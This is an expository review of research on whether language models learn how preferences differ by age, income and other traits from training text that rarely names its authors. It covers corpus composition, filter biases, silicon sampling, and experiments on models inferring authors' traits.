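# Whether Language Models Learn How Preferences Vary with Personal Characteristics from Text That Rarely Describes Its Authors

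## What would it mean for a language model to know how preferences vary between people?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a passage, and it writes by drawing from those probabilities one piece at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their developers train them on enormous quantities of human writing, including novels, journalism, personal essays and online discussion. Much of this writing shows what its authors care about, such as which lives they envy, which sacrifices they regret and what they want to avoid. It shows far less often who the authors were. A complaint about night shifts may come from a man of 24 or from a mother of three, and the reader usually cannot tell which. It is an open question whether a model can still learn from such text how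 preferences differ between kinds of people, or learns only what people want on the whole.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model predicts the next piece of text across a very large corpus, and each error leads to a small adjustment of its internal numbers. The result is called a base model. A base model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes the usual steps. The model first learns to imitate example dialogues (supervised fine-tuning), and later stages adjust it towards answers that people or other AI systems prefer, for instance by teaching it to favour the better of two candidates. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model of the same name, follows the same order and adds reinforcement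 learning, which is training by reward. The final model is called instruction-tuned, meaning that it answers requests.

In that description, "preferences" means a rater's liking for one reply over another. Below, the word has a broader meaning, covering what a person would choose or how much of one good they would give up for another, such as how much yearly income for an extra year of life. It also includes opinions and tastes when a study measures them.

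Laubrock reports an influential view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it a format and a style. If that is right, most of what a model knows about differences between people has to come from the pretraining text, and post-training affects how much of that knowledge the user sees. Experimenters still often exclude base models for practical reasons. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, the economists Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) used only instruction-tuned models because a base model may not choose consistently between A and B.

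In demographic conditioning, researchers put a person's age, sex, income or similar traits into the prompt and ask the model to answer as that person. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) gives the example of a model filling in a whole questionnaire as a woman in her thirties. Many such simulated respondents make up a silicon sample, a practice that Kumagae and Kaneko trace to 2023 work by Argyle and colleagues. Some versions start from real people, as in a test by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, whose *Methodology* (2026) describes giving each human respondent an AI counterpart with the same characteristics.

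Researchers commonly get a percentage from a model either by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options before it writes anything. Saying that a model "gives 60% yes" means only that one of these methods produced that figure. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) uses the second method, taking the probabilities of five answer letters and rescaling them to add up to one.

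### The mapping

The mapping is the relation that gives, for each combination of personal characteristics, how people with those characteristics tend to choose. In symbols it is

p(choice | characteristics, question)

which reads: the probability of a choice, given the person's characteristics and the question. A model that has learned the mapping can, at least in principle, change its answer with the characteristics as the choices of real people change.

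Even a few traits make this table long. Occhipinti and colleagues sort people by two genders, eight age bands, three races and three levels of education, which gives 144 combinations, each with its own row for every question. Their experiments use at most two of the four traits at a time, because narrower profiles leave too few people in each group to establish how the group really answers. The mapping is therefore hard to measure in humans, apart from any difficulty a model may have with it.

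Each row of the table holds a full spread of answers, which an average can hide. In an example from the same study, four men and four women rated how offensive a Reddit comment was, and both groups averaged 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1. The men all chose the second or third of the five steps, while two of the women chose the lowest step, one the middle and one the highest. The example shows why matching a group's average is weak evidence that a model has the whole row right, though eight raters are too few to show anything about men and women in general.

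At a minimum, a model might know the average preference of a whole population, such as how many people out of a hundred would say yes. The mapping adds group differences, which are the gaps between two groups' average answers to the same question. Neither is enough to know one individual's preference. If 70% of a group say yes, three in ten say no, and the group's percentage doesn't identify them. People also sometimes answer the same question differently at different times. Researchers measure this with the test-retest correlation, which captures how closely the answers of the same person, or the same model, agree when a question is repeated. Abdel Haq and colleagues regard the preferences of specific individuals, as opposed to population averages, as the strongest possible test of a model and as beyond what their own data can establish.

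A model can have the average without the rest because the average is a sum:

p(choice | question) = Σ (share of the group in the population) × p(choice | group, question)

The sum runs over all groups, so very different tables can produce the same total. Counting the ballots in an election, for example, reveals the result but not how young people voted. Text has no author labels when neither the text nor anything attached to it states the writer's characteristics. Such text is like the ballots, except that its subject and style can reveal something about the writer. What a model can learn from it about how preferences vary between groups depends a good deal on how much they reveal.

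Going in the other direction, from the groups to the average, is easier. Someone who knows every row of the table and the size of each group can calculate the average. Knowing only the gap between groups is not enough, because young people could be 20 points more in favour whether the average is 20% or 80%.

### Two groups and one average

In an invented population, half the people are young and half are old. If 70% of the young and 50% of the old answer yes to a question, the average is 60%. A model that predicts 60% for both groups gets the average exactly right and misses each group by only 10 percentage points. Its results would look good in most reports, but they contain no information about how answers vary with age.

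The average-only baseline predicts the population average for every group, so it uses no personal information. To support a claim that a model knows how groups differ, the model has to predict better than this baseline. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) uses a baseline of this kind, called the "survey-center baseline", but its centre gives every demographic group equal weight, whatever the group's size.

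Other wrong answers reach the same average. The figures below are percentages of yes answers, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

| | Young | Old | Average | Error in each group | Group difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 70 | 50 | 60 | – | 20 |
| Average-only baseline | 60 | 60 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Model that exaggerates | 80 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 40 |
| Model that has it backwards | 50 | 70 | 60 | 20 | −20 |

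The baseline and the exaggerating model have the same error, although the baseline does not account for age and the other model gets the direction of the age difference right but makes it too large. A researcher who reports only the average error cannot tell them apart. da Silva and colleagues illustrate this problem with three groups and three hypothetical models. One model gives every group the same answers, another makes the groups differ too much, and the last produces the right amount of difference but attaches it to the wrong groups. All three reproduce the overall distribution of answers perfectly, and their accuracy group by group is nearly identical. da Silva and colleagues therefore separately score how close the model comes to each group, how much the groups differ, and whether the same groups resemble each other in the model as in the survey.

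In this example, knowing the mapping also doesn't help with guessing each person's answer. Someone who knows only the average will guess yes every time and be right for 60% of people. Someone who knows the mapping perfectly will also be right for 60%, because yes is right for 70% of the young and either guess is right for half of the old. The difference between the groups doesn't change which answer is the better guess for either of them. If only 40% of the old said yes, someone who knew the mapping would guess no for them and be right for 65% of people overall, compared with 55% for someone who always guessed yes.

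So the conclusion can depend on the choice of measure. Kumagae and Kaneko distinguish studies that check whether each simulated answer matches the real respondent's from studies that compare the spread of answers in simulated and human populations. In the 70/50 case, the first kind of study would find age useless, while the second would find a 20-point gap if it looked at young and old people separately.

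### Why a model might fail the test

Abdel Haq and colleagues raised this question in a May 2026 paper in which GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's leading model, chose between pairs of life stories. They wrote that information about the respondent should help a model in principle, but they doubted that models "would learn the mapping between a person's characteristics and their preferences" when many of the texts they are trained on reveal little or nothing about the writer.

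Survey researchers such as Smith (2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*) need to know whether the doubt is justified, because a silicon sample that only repeats the average can't show how groups differ. People who let an AI choose for them also need to know, because an assistant that has learned only the average will serve users with unusual preferences badly. Models already make decisions in health, education and law, as Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*.

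If telling a model who the respondent is doesn't improve its predictions, there may have been nothing to gain. If young and old people both answer yes 60% of the time, the average-only baseline is correct and no model could improve on it. This explanation, no signal, is about people, so only human data can confirm it. Signal also comes in degrees, and how much there is depends on the measure, as the guessing game above shows.

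Another possibility is that the groups do differ but the model never learned how. The economists suspect this, and the ballot-box argument gives their suspicion some support. Such a model might ignore the characteristics, or it might respond to them incorrectly, for example by answering according to a stereotype from its training text.

The remaining possibility is that the model learned the mapping but does not use it when it answers. Laubrock documents this kind of gap on another task. He uses the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, which separates the cues available in a situation from how a judge uses them. Psychologists can only infer how human judges use cues from their judgments, but researchers can also record a language model's internal states. They can therefore test separately whether the cues exist, whether the model represents them and whether its answer draws on them.

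Laubrock gave six base models and their post-trained versions German texts and asked whether a human or an AI had written each one. Probes, simple classifiers fitted to the models' internal states, distinguished the two kinds of text well. The models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Post-training made the answers less sensitive to the difference on average, though on a different task, judging whether negated statements are true, it corrected answers that several base models had got wrong. The experiment did not test preferences, and the models had the text they were judging in the prompt, whereas a model would have to learn how preferences vary with personal characteristics during training. The experiment shows that a model can represent a distinction without using it in its answers, but not how often this happens with age or income.

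A model that has not learned a difference between groups can give the same answers as one that has learned it but does not use it. In the two-group example, both may produce 60% and 60%. Even a backwards answer does not show that the model failed to learn the difference, since Laubrock found backwards answers alongside sound internal representations. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to look inside the model, or change something and see whether the missing difference appears. For example, a researcher can compare a base model with its own instruction-tuned version, as Occhipinti and colleagues do for 11 pairs. If the base model gives 70% and 50% where the instruction-tuned version gives 60% and 60%, pretraining taught the difference and post-training suppressed it.

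More than one explanation can hold at once, for different traits or questions, and each calls for a different remedy. If age does not predict a respondent's answers, a better model will not help, and the pollster has to find out something else about the respondent. If the model never learned the mapping, it needs other training data, perhaps text with author labels. If the model learned the mapping but does not use it, a different prompt might be enough.

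## How much does training text say about the people who wrote it?

Abdel Haq and colleagues' doubt depends on how little training text reveals about its writers. Outsiders can check this only where developers describe or publish their corpora. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, covers two generations of Meta's Llama models. For the first, Meta listed seven sources and their shares. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 67%, and C4, a cleaned subset of it, another 15%. Code, Wikipedia and books made up 4.5% each, and scientific papers and the question site Stack Exchange made up the rest. For Llama 2, Meta disclosed only that it had used a new mix of publicly available sources. The corpus measurements below therefore come from open collections, and applying them to GPT-5.4 or Claude assumes that those models were trained on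 similar text.

### Who makes websites

A crawler saves the text and address of a web page, but no record of the author's age, family or income. Many sites have a page where their owners introduce themselves, and in *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used these pages to find out whose writing a crawl contains. They went through 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023, kept pages that were probably in English, and searched for addresses containing "about", "about-me", "about-us" or "bio". They found 10.3 million websites this way. From each site they also took one other page at random as a sample of the owner's other text.

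Organisations ran about 7.7 million of the sites and individuals about 2.6 million. On the individuals' pages, the researchers looked for social roles in sentences such as "I am a designer, entrepreneur, and mother". A language model they trained on hand-labelled sentences found at least one role on 77.7% of these pages, and an average of 5.5 on the pages that had any. Another tool used place names to assign a country to 63.2% of all the sites, and the researchers estimate that about 91% of these assignments are right.

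Many of the roles are jobs, with the arts, design and media well ahead of other fields. Others concern family or religion, such as "mummy", "catholic" and "atheist", which are among the 780 roles that the tool found at least 1,000 times each. Lucy and colleagues left out race and gender because these appear less often on about pages and a wrong guess could do harm. They did not extract age or income either, though a job gives some hint of income.

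The study selected sites that have an about page, so its 77.7% doesn't measure how common such sites are or how much personal web writing has an author label. More importantly, the description is usually on a different page from the opinions. Suppose a nurse writes on her about page that she is 52 and has two grown sons, and complains about night shifts in a blog post. Pretraining usually treats these pages as two unrelated documents. Unless the post repeats her name or some other detail, nothing connects the complaint with a 52-year-old mother. Soni, Schwartz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Large Human Language Models* that standard training treats texts by the same person as independent, and so treats everything as the work of a single universal author.

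About pages are also a small part of the web. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned Common Crawl corpus of 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) into 24 formats, using a small classifier trained to reproduce a large Llama model's labels. Personal about pages made up 1.1% of the corpus and personal blogs 22.9%, about twenty times as much. These percentages don't show how often bloggers mention who they are.

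### Which authors the filters remove

Before training, developers discard pages that they consider poor or that seem to be in the wrong language. Lucy and colleagues ran ten such filters on the sampled pages and compared the results by owner. With most filters, they tried removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages and, separately, keeping only the highest-scoring 10%. A group whose pages scored like everyone else's would therefore lose about 10% of them in the first test and keep about 10% in the second.

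The rules on length, repetition and common words that Google DeepMind used for its model Gopher removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. The researchers had expected organisations to lose a smaller share, because they have professional editors. The difference slightly favours text in which people might describe themselves.

Among individuals, the share of pages that filters kept varied widely by occupation. One filter copied the filtering method used for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and scored pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. At its strictest cutoff, it kept 38% of news correspondents' pages and 37% of game developers' pages. At its most lenient, it removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents' pages. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored somewhat lower on all the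 filters that compare pages with a reference collection, though the relationship was weak.

A page's chance of being kept could rise or fall with its author's family role or religion, depending on the filter. A filter trained to recognise Wikipedia-like text removed 20% of the pages by women who called themselves "momma", twice the overall rate. Another, which scores how English a page looks, kept 29% of the "mummy" pages and 32% of the "christian" pages when set to keep only the top-scoring tenth of all pages. Language filters also removed pages linked to some regions more often than others. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe, partly because some pages mix languages and partly because the filter misclassified foreign names as foreign text.

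Much of this comes from subject matter. In Lucy and colleagues' regressions, many topics had a stronger effect on a page's score than its region or whether an individual owned the site. A home inspector's pages probably score low because they discuss houses and services. Filtering them out still removes text in which home inspectors show what they care about. The researchers tested each filter separately, but developers apply several in sequence, so the combined effect is unknown.

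Wettig and colleagues measured how two newer filters change the mix of formats. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value, and the DCLM filter favours text that resembles a reference collection of mostly GPT-4 conversations. The figures are percentages of the corpus.

| Format | Before these filters | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
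| User reviews | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Personal about pages | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Interviews and other transcripts | 2.5 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Essays, profiles, memoirs, obituaries | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Encyclopaedia-style articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |

The first four rows cover text that ordinary people write in their own name. The FineWeb-Edu filter cuts their combined share from 34.2% to 21.0% and raises the share of academic and encyclopaedic text from 6.3% to 24.9%. Training text selected this way contains less writing by people about themselves and more by specialists about other people. The DCLM filter instead increases the share of blogs and comments, so how much web text reveals about its writers depends on the filter.

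Filters can also remove words that would reveal a writer's characteristics. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined Common Crawl sentences that mention gender or regional origin and that at least one of four filters had flagged. Within that set, a list of sexual terms used in making C4 flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged a slightly larger share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people. Two annotators who read a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The study covers mentions of people regardless of who wrote them, but writers who say they are transgender use the same words.

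### Texts in which an author and a trait meet

Information about an author is most useful when it appears in the same text as a preference. The clearest case is when a writer mentions a trait in passing, as in a review that says "as a mother of two, I would pay more for the bigger car". Blogs, comments and reviews are natural places for such remarks. People tend to mention a trait when it supports their point, so parenthood, occupation, illness and age probably come up more than income does. Writers are likely to leave out traits that everyone in the discussion shares or that they consider normal.

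On a forum for new fathers, retired teachers or members of a church, the forum's name indicates what kind of person wrote each post, even if no one describes himself. It usually reveals only the trait that brought the members together, and some posts will come from visitors who may not share it. Wettig and colleagues can't show how much of this text there is, because they merged forums with comment sections after their model had trouble telling them apart.

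Profile biographies on social media are short and plentiful. *Building the Ipseome* (Jones, 2026) presents open datasets on how people describe themselves. The broadest dataset uses the biographies of people whose tweets appeared in a 1% random sample of all tweets from 2012 to 2023, and counts how many people in each of 32 countries used a given word about themselves each year. Political words became more common in 30 of the 32 countries. Biographies can also mention a job, parenthood, a football team or a star sign.

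Jones stresses that people choose what to leave out. A man who does not write "father" may still have children, so a missing word is poor evidence that a trait is absent. Other parts of the collection could help measure these omissions. In one survey, 611 American adults described themselves in their own words, and the published file lists available demographics next to each description. A researcher could use the file to calculate how many people of a given age or ethnicity mention that trait unprompted. Biographies, like about pages, may also be missing from the corpus even when it includes the person's posts.

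Journalists often introduce the person they interview by name, age, job and town, then report the person's opinions. This makes a newspaper interview close to ideal as a training example. But religion and income usually appear only if the interview is about those subjects, and journalists often choose people to interview because they are unusual.

Memoirs and letters can reveal nearly everything about their writers, including sex, class, family and faith, and they describe real choices and their consequences. But memoirs are long, and models train on limited stretches of text. Wettig and colleagues used stretches of 2,048 tokens, a few pages of print, so a childhood in chapter one and a career decision in chapter nine would never appear together. Developers of large models use longer stretches, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it for whole books.

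Book authors are also an unrepresentative group. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) classified the writers in a book collection by gender, race, sexual orientation and religion for each decade. Men outnumbered women, though less so in recent decades, and most authors were white, heterosexual and Christian. The collection overlaps heavily with Books3, a set of about 200,000 books that developers have used to train language models. Books3 includes 92% of the collection's titles from the 2000s.

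Dialect can give clues about who wrote a text, even when the text doesn't describe its author. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 open corpora for African American Language, a variety of English that many, but not all, Black Americans use. A classifier assigned 0.12% of the documents in Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo model, to this variety, and 0.03% in a sample of FineWeb, a much larger web corpus. Thirteen of 16 automatic filters were more likely to remove documents in African American Language than documents in mainstream white English.

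These small shares are probably still too high. Three native speakers checked a sample from C4 and found that more than half of the texts the classifier had picked out had no features of the dialect. Of the texts that did, they judged 51% unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Many of these looked machine-generated, and others were advertising in which companies imitated the dialect. A model that inferred an author's race from dialect would often be wrong.

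### Reports about groups

Some text reports the preferences of groups directly, so it is informative even when nothing is known about its author. For example, a poll table might show that 70% of young people and 50% of old people favour a proposal. Pollsters commonly break results down by age, sex, education, region and party, but usually one trait at a time, which leaves out combinations such as young Catholic women on low incomes. They also choose questions based on the news, so there are far more tables on elections than on whether people would give up income for a shorter commute.

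Social scientists fill some of these gaps by studying income, family situation and religion in detail, and economists estimate trade-offs of this kind. They often report their results as regression coefficients, so a reader has to work out what a particular group would choose. Journalists put such findings into plain sentences, for example that younger workers care more about flexible hours, but they often leave out the size of the difference and favor surprising results.

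Everyday writing also contains many claims about what groups like, many of them made by outsiders. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) examines this for food and clothing. The researchers had OLMo-7B complete sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures probably eats or wears, 300 times per culture. They could study the answers alongside the model's training text, Dolma, because it is public and searchable.

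### The missing measurement

No published study appears to give the share of text with author labels in Dolma, FineWeb or a similar corpus, so the figures above are substitutes. The 1.1% for personal about pages excludes blog posts in which the writer mentions her age, and includes pages that state only a hobby.

A rough count of how often writers describe themselves looks feasible. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) used a search index to count exact phrases in Dolma and in an older corpus called the Pile, to trace where chatbots learn to talk about themselves. "As an AI language model" occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma and never in the Pile. The same index could count "as a mother of two" or "I'm a retired teacher", though it would miss unusual wordings and wrongly include characters in novels. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in chatbot conversations,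 where its extraction tool has to separate what users reveal about themselves from what they invent for fictional characters. Author identifiers would also help, and many datasets contain anonymous ones. But according to *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (2026), no cleaned corpus with them was ready to use, so its researchers built one covering more than 150,000 authors.

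A low share would not by itself prove Abdel Haq and colleagues right, because the corpora are so large. Deas and colleagues' classifier picked out 0.12% of Dolma, which is 3.1 million documents. Even a phrase that occurs only 0.28 times per billion tokens appears about 730 times in Dolma's 2.6 trillion tokens.

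## How could a model learn the mapping without being told who wrote what?

A model could learn from three kinds of evidence how choices vary with personal characteristics. In a small share of texts, writers mention a trait and a preference together. Pollsters and researchers publish results about groups. Different kinds of people also write differently, so a model predicts the next word better if it infers what kind of person is writing.

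### Writers who state a trait and a preference

The car review contains the words "as a mother of two, I would pay more for the bigger car". If the model gives "bigger" a low probability after "the", training makes the word slightly more likely in such a sentence. One review has almost no effect, but thousands of similar remarks by parents change the model in the same direction. When a researcher later asks the model to answer as a mother of two, the prompt contains words that the model already associates with choosing the bigger car.

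The model learns from such remarks how people choose when they mention the trait, but others with the same trait may choose differently. Suppose half of all old people support a proposal. Opponents mention their age in one text out of ten, because it is part of their argument, and supporters mention theirs in one out of fifty. If 100 old people write one text each, five of the texts that mention age oppose the proposal and one supports it. A model that learned only from those six would estimate support among old people at 17%, even though every writer was honest.

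One statement about a person can label everything they write, if their texts can be linked. *SPARC* (2026), which introduces a collection of transcribed speech for studying speakers' profiles, describes an older dataset built this way, called RedDust. Its makers searched Reddit for phrases in which users disclose their profession, hobby, family status, age or gender, and labelled more than 300,000 users. Anyone who knows the usernames can then apply each user's label to their other comments. But a model in pretraining usually gets a person's texts separately, as with the nurse's about page and blog post.

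Recent models can sometimes connect such texts anyway. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the writer of a single text without web access or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments. A model can hardly produce a username it has never seen, which suggests that its training data included Reddit text with usernames attached. The model also named the right reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Nobody had published those reviews or the reviewers' names, so the model must have matched the reviews to other writing by the same people.

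In principle, such a model could connect the nurse's complaint with her age and her two sons. Desai and colleagues did not test whether models do this. Models also recognize mainly the writing of people who have published a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 identified fewer than 2% of texts by authors it had rated as completely unknown to it.

### Published results about groups

A poll table showing that 70% of young people and 50% of old people favour a proposal gives a model two rows of the mapping. To use these rows, the model has to retain the figures, connect a prompt such as "you are 70 years old" with the row for old people, and then give "yes" a probability of 50%. Any of these steps can fail. A model might correctly complete a news sentence about support among pensioners but fail to use the figure when it answers as a pensioner.

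How easily a model recalls a fact probably depends on how often the fact appeared in training. In Desai and colleagues' experiment, more reasoning before answering hardly helped Fable 5.2 with Reddit users it rated very familiar (88% correct against 89%). For users it rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% to 38%. Similarly, a model may recall a well-known difference between age groups in poll results immediately and an obscure one only after some reasoning, but the experiment was about authors' names, not polls.

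Even perfect recall of published tables leaves gaps, because most tables cover one trait at a time. Suppose half of a population is young, half are women, and age and sex are unrelated. Support for a proposal is 60% overall, 70% among the young and 65% among women. Adding the two differences to the average gives 75% for young women, but any figure from 40% to 100% is consistent with the tables. It would be 40%, for example, if all young men, 90% of old women and 10% of old men were in favour.

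A researcher could measure how much a model relies on recall by testing it on survey questions whose group results were published before the developer collected the training data, and on questions nobody had asked by then. A model that gets the age differences right only on the first set is probably repeating what pollsters published.

### Style as a stand-in for the trait

In most text, writers don't state their traits or report poll results, so the model has only the writing itself. Groups differ in how they write and what they write about. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 survey respondents who had reported their own characteristics. News and social issues were the subject of 15.3% of posts by respondents aged 18 to 24 and 48.7% of posts by those aged 65 and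 over. If a post is equally likely to come from either group before its subject is known, one on news or social issues is about three times as likely to come from the older group. Only 16 respondents were under 25, so the figure for the younger group is rough.

The invented population of young and old people shows why next-word prediction rewards attention to style. Suppose 75% of the young and 25% of the old write in style 1, and everyone else writes in style 2. Of the people who write in style 1, 70% say yes to a question, compared with 50% of those who write in style 2. A model that ignores style predicts a 60% chance of yes every time. A model that takes style into account predicts 70% for style 1 and 50% for style 2, and its average error on these answers, as training measures it, is about 3% lower. The gain is small, but the same distinction helps predict many other words in the text,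 so the model can learn it without being told that the two styles exist.

To get from style to the mapping, the model has to chain two relations together:

p(choice | trait) = Σ p(choice | style) × p(style | trait)

Summing over all styles gives 65% for the young (0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 50%) and 55% for the old (0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 50%).

The formula holds only if people who write in the same style are equally likely to make a given choice whether or not they have the trait. Otherwise, the first term has to be p(choice | style, trait), which nobody can calculate without knowing who has the trait. The table illustrates this with 800 people and shows how many in each group say yes.

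| | Young, style 1 | Young, style 2 | Old, style 1 | Old, style 2 | Yes among the young | Yes among the old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 300 | 100 | 100 | 300 | | |
| Yes, if only style matters | 210 | 50 | 70 | 150 | 65% | 55% |
| Yes, if age matters too | 220 | 60 | 60 | 140 | 70% | 50% |

In both cases, 280 of the 400 people who write in style 1 say yes, as do 200 of the 400 who write in style 2. Text without ages is therefore the same in both, and a model that relies on the chain estimates 65% for the young and 55% for the old either way. If age matters too, the true gap is 20 points and the model finds only half of it. The error could be much larger, because the same totals for each style are also compatible with the young being 70 points more in favour than the old, or 30 points less.

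The chain keeps more of the gap when style separates the groups better. If all young people wrote in style 1 and all old people in style 2, it would keep the whole gap. Large models can distinguish far more than two styles, and writing seems to carry more information about its authors than simple measures capture. Pagan and colleagues had three language models choose which posts to recommend, and found that the choices favoured some groups of authors even when the models saw only the text. Holding topic, length, sentiment and similar features constant typically shrank the links between these choices and the authors' characteristics by about a third. Chance aside, the rest must come from features of the writing that the researchers did not measure. But a trait that changes people's choices without changing how they write, as having savings might, leaves no trace for a model to find.

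### Two clusters without names

Imagine a corpus in which no writer gives an age and nobody writes about age groups. A model trained on it might sort the authors into two clusters, A and B, and predict each cluster's answers well. It still could not tell which cluster is the old one. If the young and old writers swapped ages, every word of the corpus would stay the same. The mathematics has the same symmetry:

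p(text) = ½ p(text | A) + ½ p(text | B)

Swapping A and B changes nothing, so no amount of unlabelled text can reveal which cluster is which. A model trained only on such text would continue an old person's diary convincingly. But if asked to answer as a 70-year-old, it would have no reason to prefer one cluster to the other, so its best answer would be the average of the two.

A small amount of labelled text can break the tie by showing which age group favours which style. Suppose that old people use style 2 three-quarters of the time, and that eleven randomly chosen old writers mention their age. The probability that most of the eleven use style 2 is 97%. Once the model has linked "old" to that style, it can use millions of unlabelled texts to learn how people who write that way choose. This is a good reason to doubt that the rarity of labelled text alone stops a model from learning the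 mapping, as Abdel Haq and colleagues suspect. In real corpora, though, many groups overlap, and people who mention their age are not a random sample of their age group. Linking age to a style also doesn't recover the part of the age gap that the chain loses.

### How well models recognise traits

Learning through style works only if models can distinguish between kinds of writers. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential test of this ability, gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight traits. GPT-4, then the strongest model, was right 85.5% of the time, with accuracy ranging from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income. Some clues were facts rather than style in the narrow sense. For instance, a commuter who mentions a "hook turn" probably lives in Melbourne, where that manoeuvre is common. After software removed explicit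 references to places, GPT-4 still got about 55% of locations right, down from 86%.

The researchers made the answer key by reading the profiles themselves, and kept only the labels they felt at least quite certain about. That left 1,066 of a possible 4,160 labels, so GPT-4's score covers only traits that a careful human reader could make out.

Another early experiment compared a model's guesses with what people had reported about themselves. The experimenters gave GPT-3.5 about 300 words from the personal essays of people who used the dating site OkCupid in 2012, leaving out essays with words that gave away the writer's gender. GPT-3.5 guessed gender correctly for 86% of writers, compared with about 50% for guessing without the text. It also did well on education (79% against 56%) and ethnicity (82% against 60%), but less well on whether the writer was over 30 (66% against 53%). It guessed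 sexual orientation correctly for only 67%, while answering "straight" every time would have been right for 93%.

Dating essays are unusually personal, and the results look much worse for short public posts. Pagan and colleagues asked models to guess nine traits from single posts averaging 92 characters. Claude was right about gender for 69% of the posts it answered, compared with 54% for always guessing the most common category, and about ideology for 35%, compared with 31%. For race it scored 79%, the same as always answering "White", and it recognised only 17% of Black authors. On the other six traits it did no better than always guessing the most common category. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini mostly declined to guess, which may reflect their post-training more than their ability to recognise these traits.

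Style can also mislead a model. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match the answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written formally and cautiously. DeepSeek V4 attributed his answer to an adult in 90% of trials, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 8%. When it wasn't given the three ages, even Fable 5 guessed close to his real age only 26% of the time. Lee selected these texts because they contradict the usual pattern, so the error rates are a poor guide to how models perform on ordinary writing. A rule that formal writers are adults may hold on average but fail for a teenager writing for a teacher. The formula's p(style | trait) changes with the audience, and a model that learned it from blogs may misapply it to exams.

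Other experiments detect traits without asking a model to name them. In one part of *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025), a program had to attribute texts to a set of known users that didn't include the real author. It tended to pick someone who shared the author's demographic traits, so people who share those traits write somewhat alike. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) estimates authors' ages from the internal values a model keeps as it reads their comments. The estimates were off by 6.56 years on average, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the median age. But a language model wrote the comments from profiles of 300 fictional authors, so the comments may show age more plainly than real people's writing does.

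### From recognising a person to predicting a choice

None of these experiments shows that a model can predict preferences from a stated trait. Recognising a writer means inferring a trait from text, p(trait | text), while the mapping predicts a choice from a trait, p(choice | trait). A model could recognise every old writer by slang and cultural references without having learned how age affects the wish for a shorter commute. In the two-group example, it would guess every writer's age group correctly and still predict 60% yes for both groups. A model that had memorised every poll table could predict group answers without being able to recognise an old person's prose.

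The comparisons of replies that developers use in post-training usually don't record who preferred which reply or why. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) had nine models describe a user who would prefer a given reply. GPT-4o then read each description and picked the reply that user would want. With descriptions by Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, it picked the intended reply 91% of the time. But inferring the kind of person from a choice is easier than predicting the choice from age or income, which requires a model to work out the person's tastes first. A description such as "values simplicity" comes close to restating a choice of the shorter reply, and the researchers steered the models away from traits like race.

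Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, prompts describing 169 groups, each defined by two traits, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. Robbani then compared how far apart the groups were in the model's internal states with how differently they had answered Pew surveys. In the best-matching parts of the model, the two sets of distances correlated at about 0.6 for groups defined by age and party, or by education and income, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was only 0.2 to 0.3 for race and religion. Some of the match arises because groups with similar opinions often have similarly worded labels, but a clear correlation remained for five of the six pairs of traits after Robbani accounted for this.

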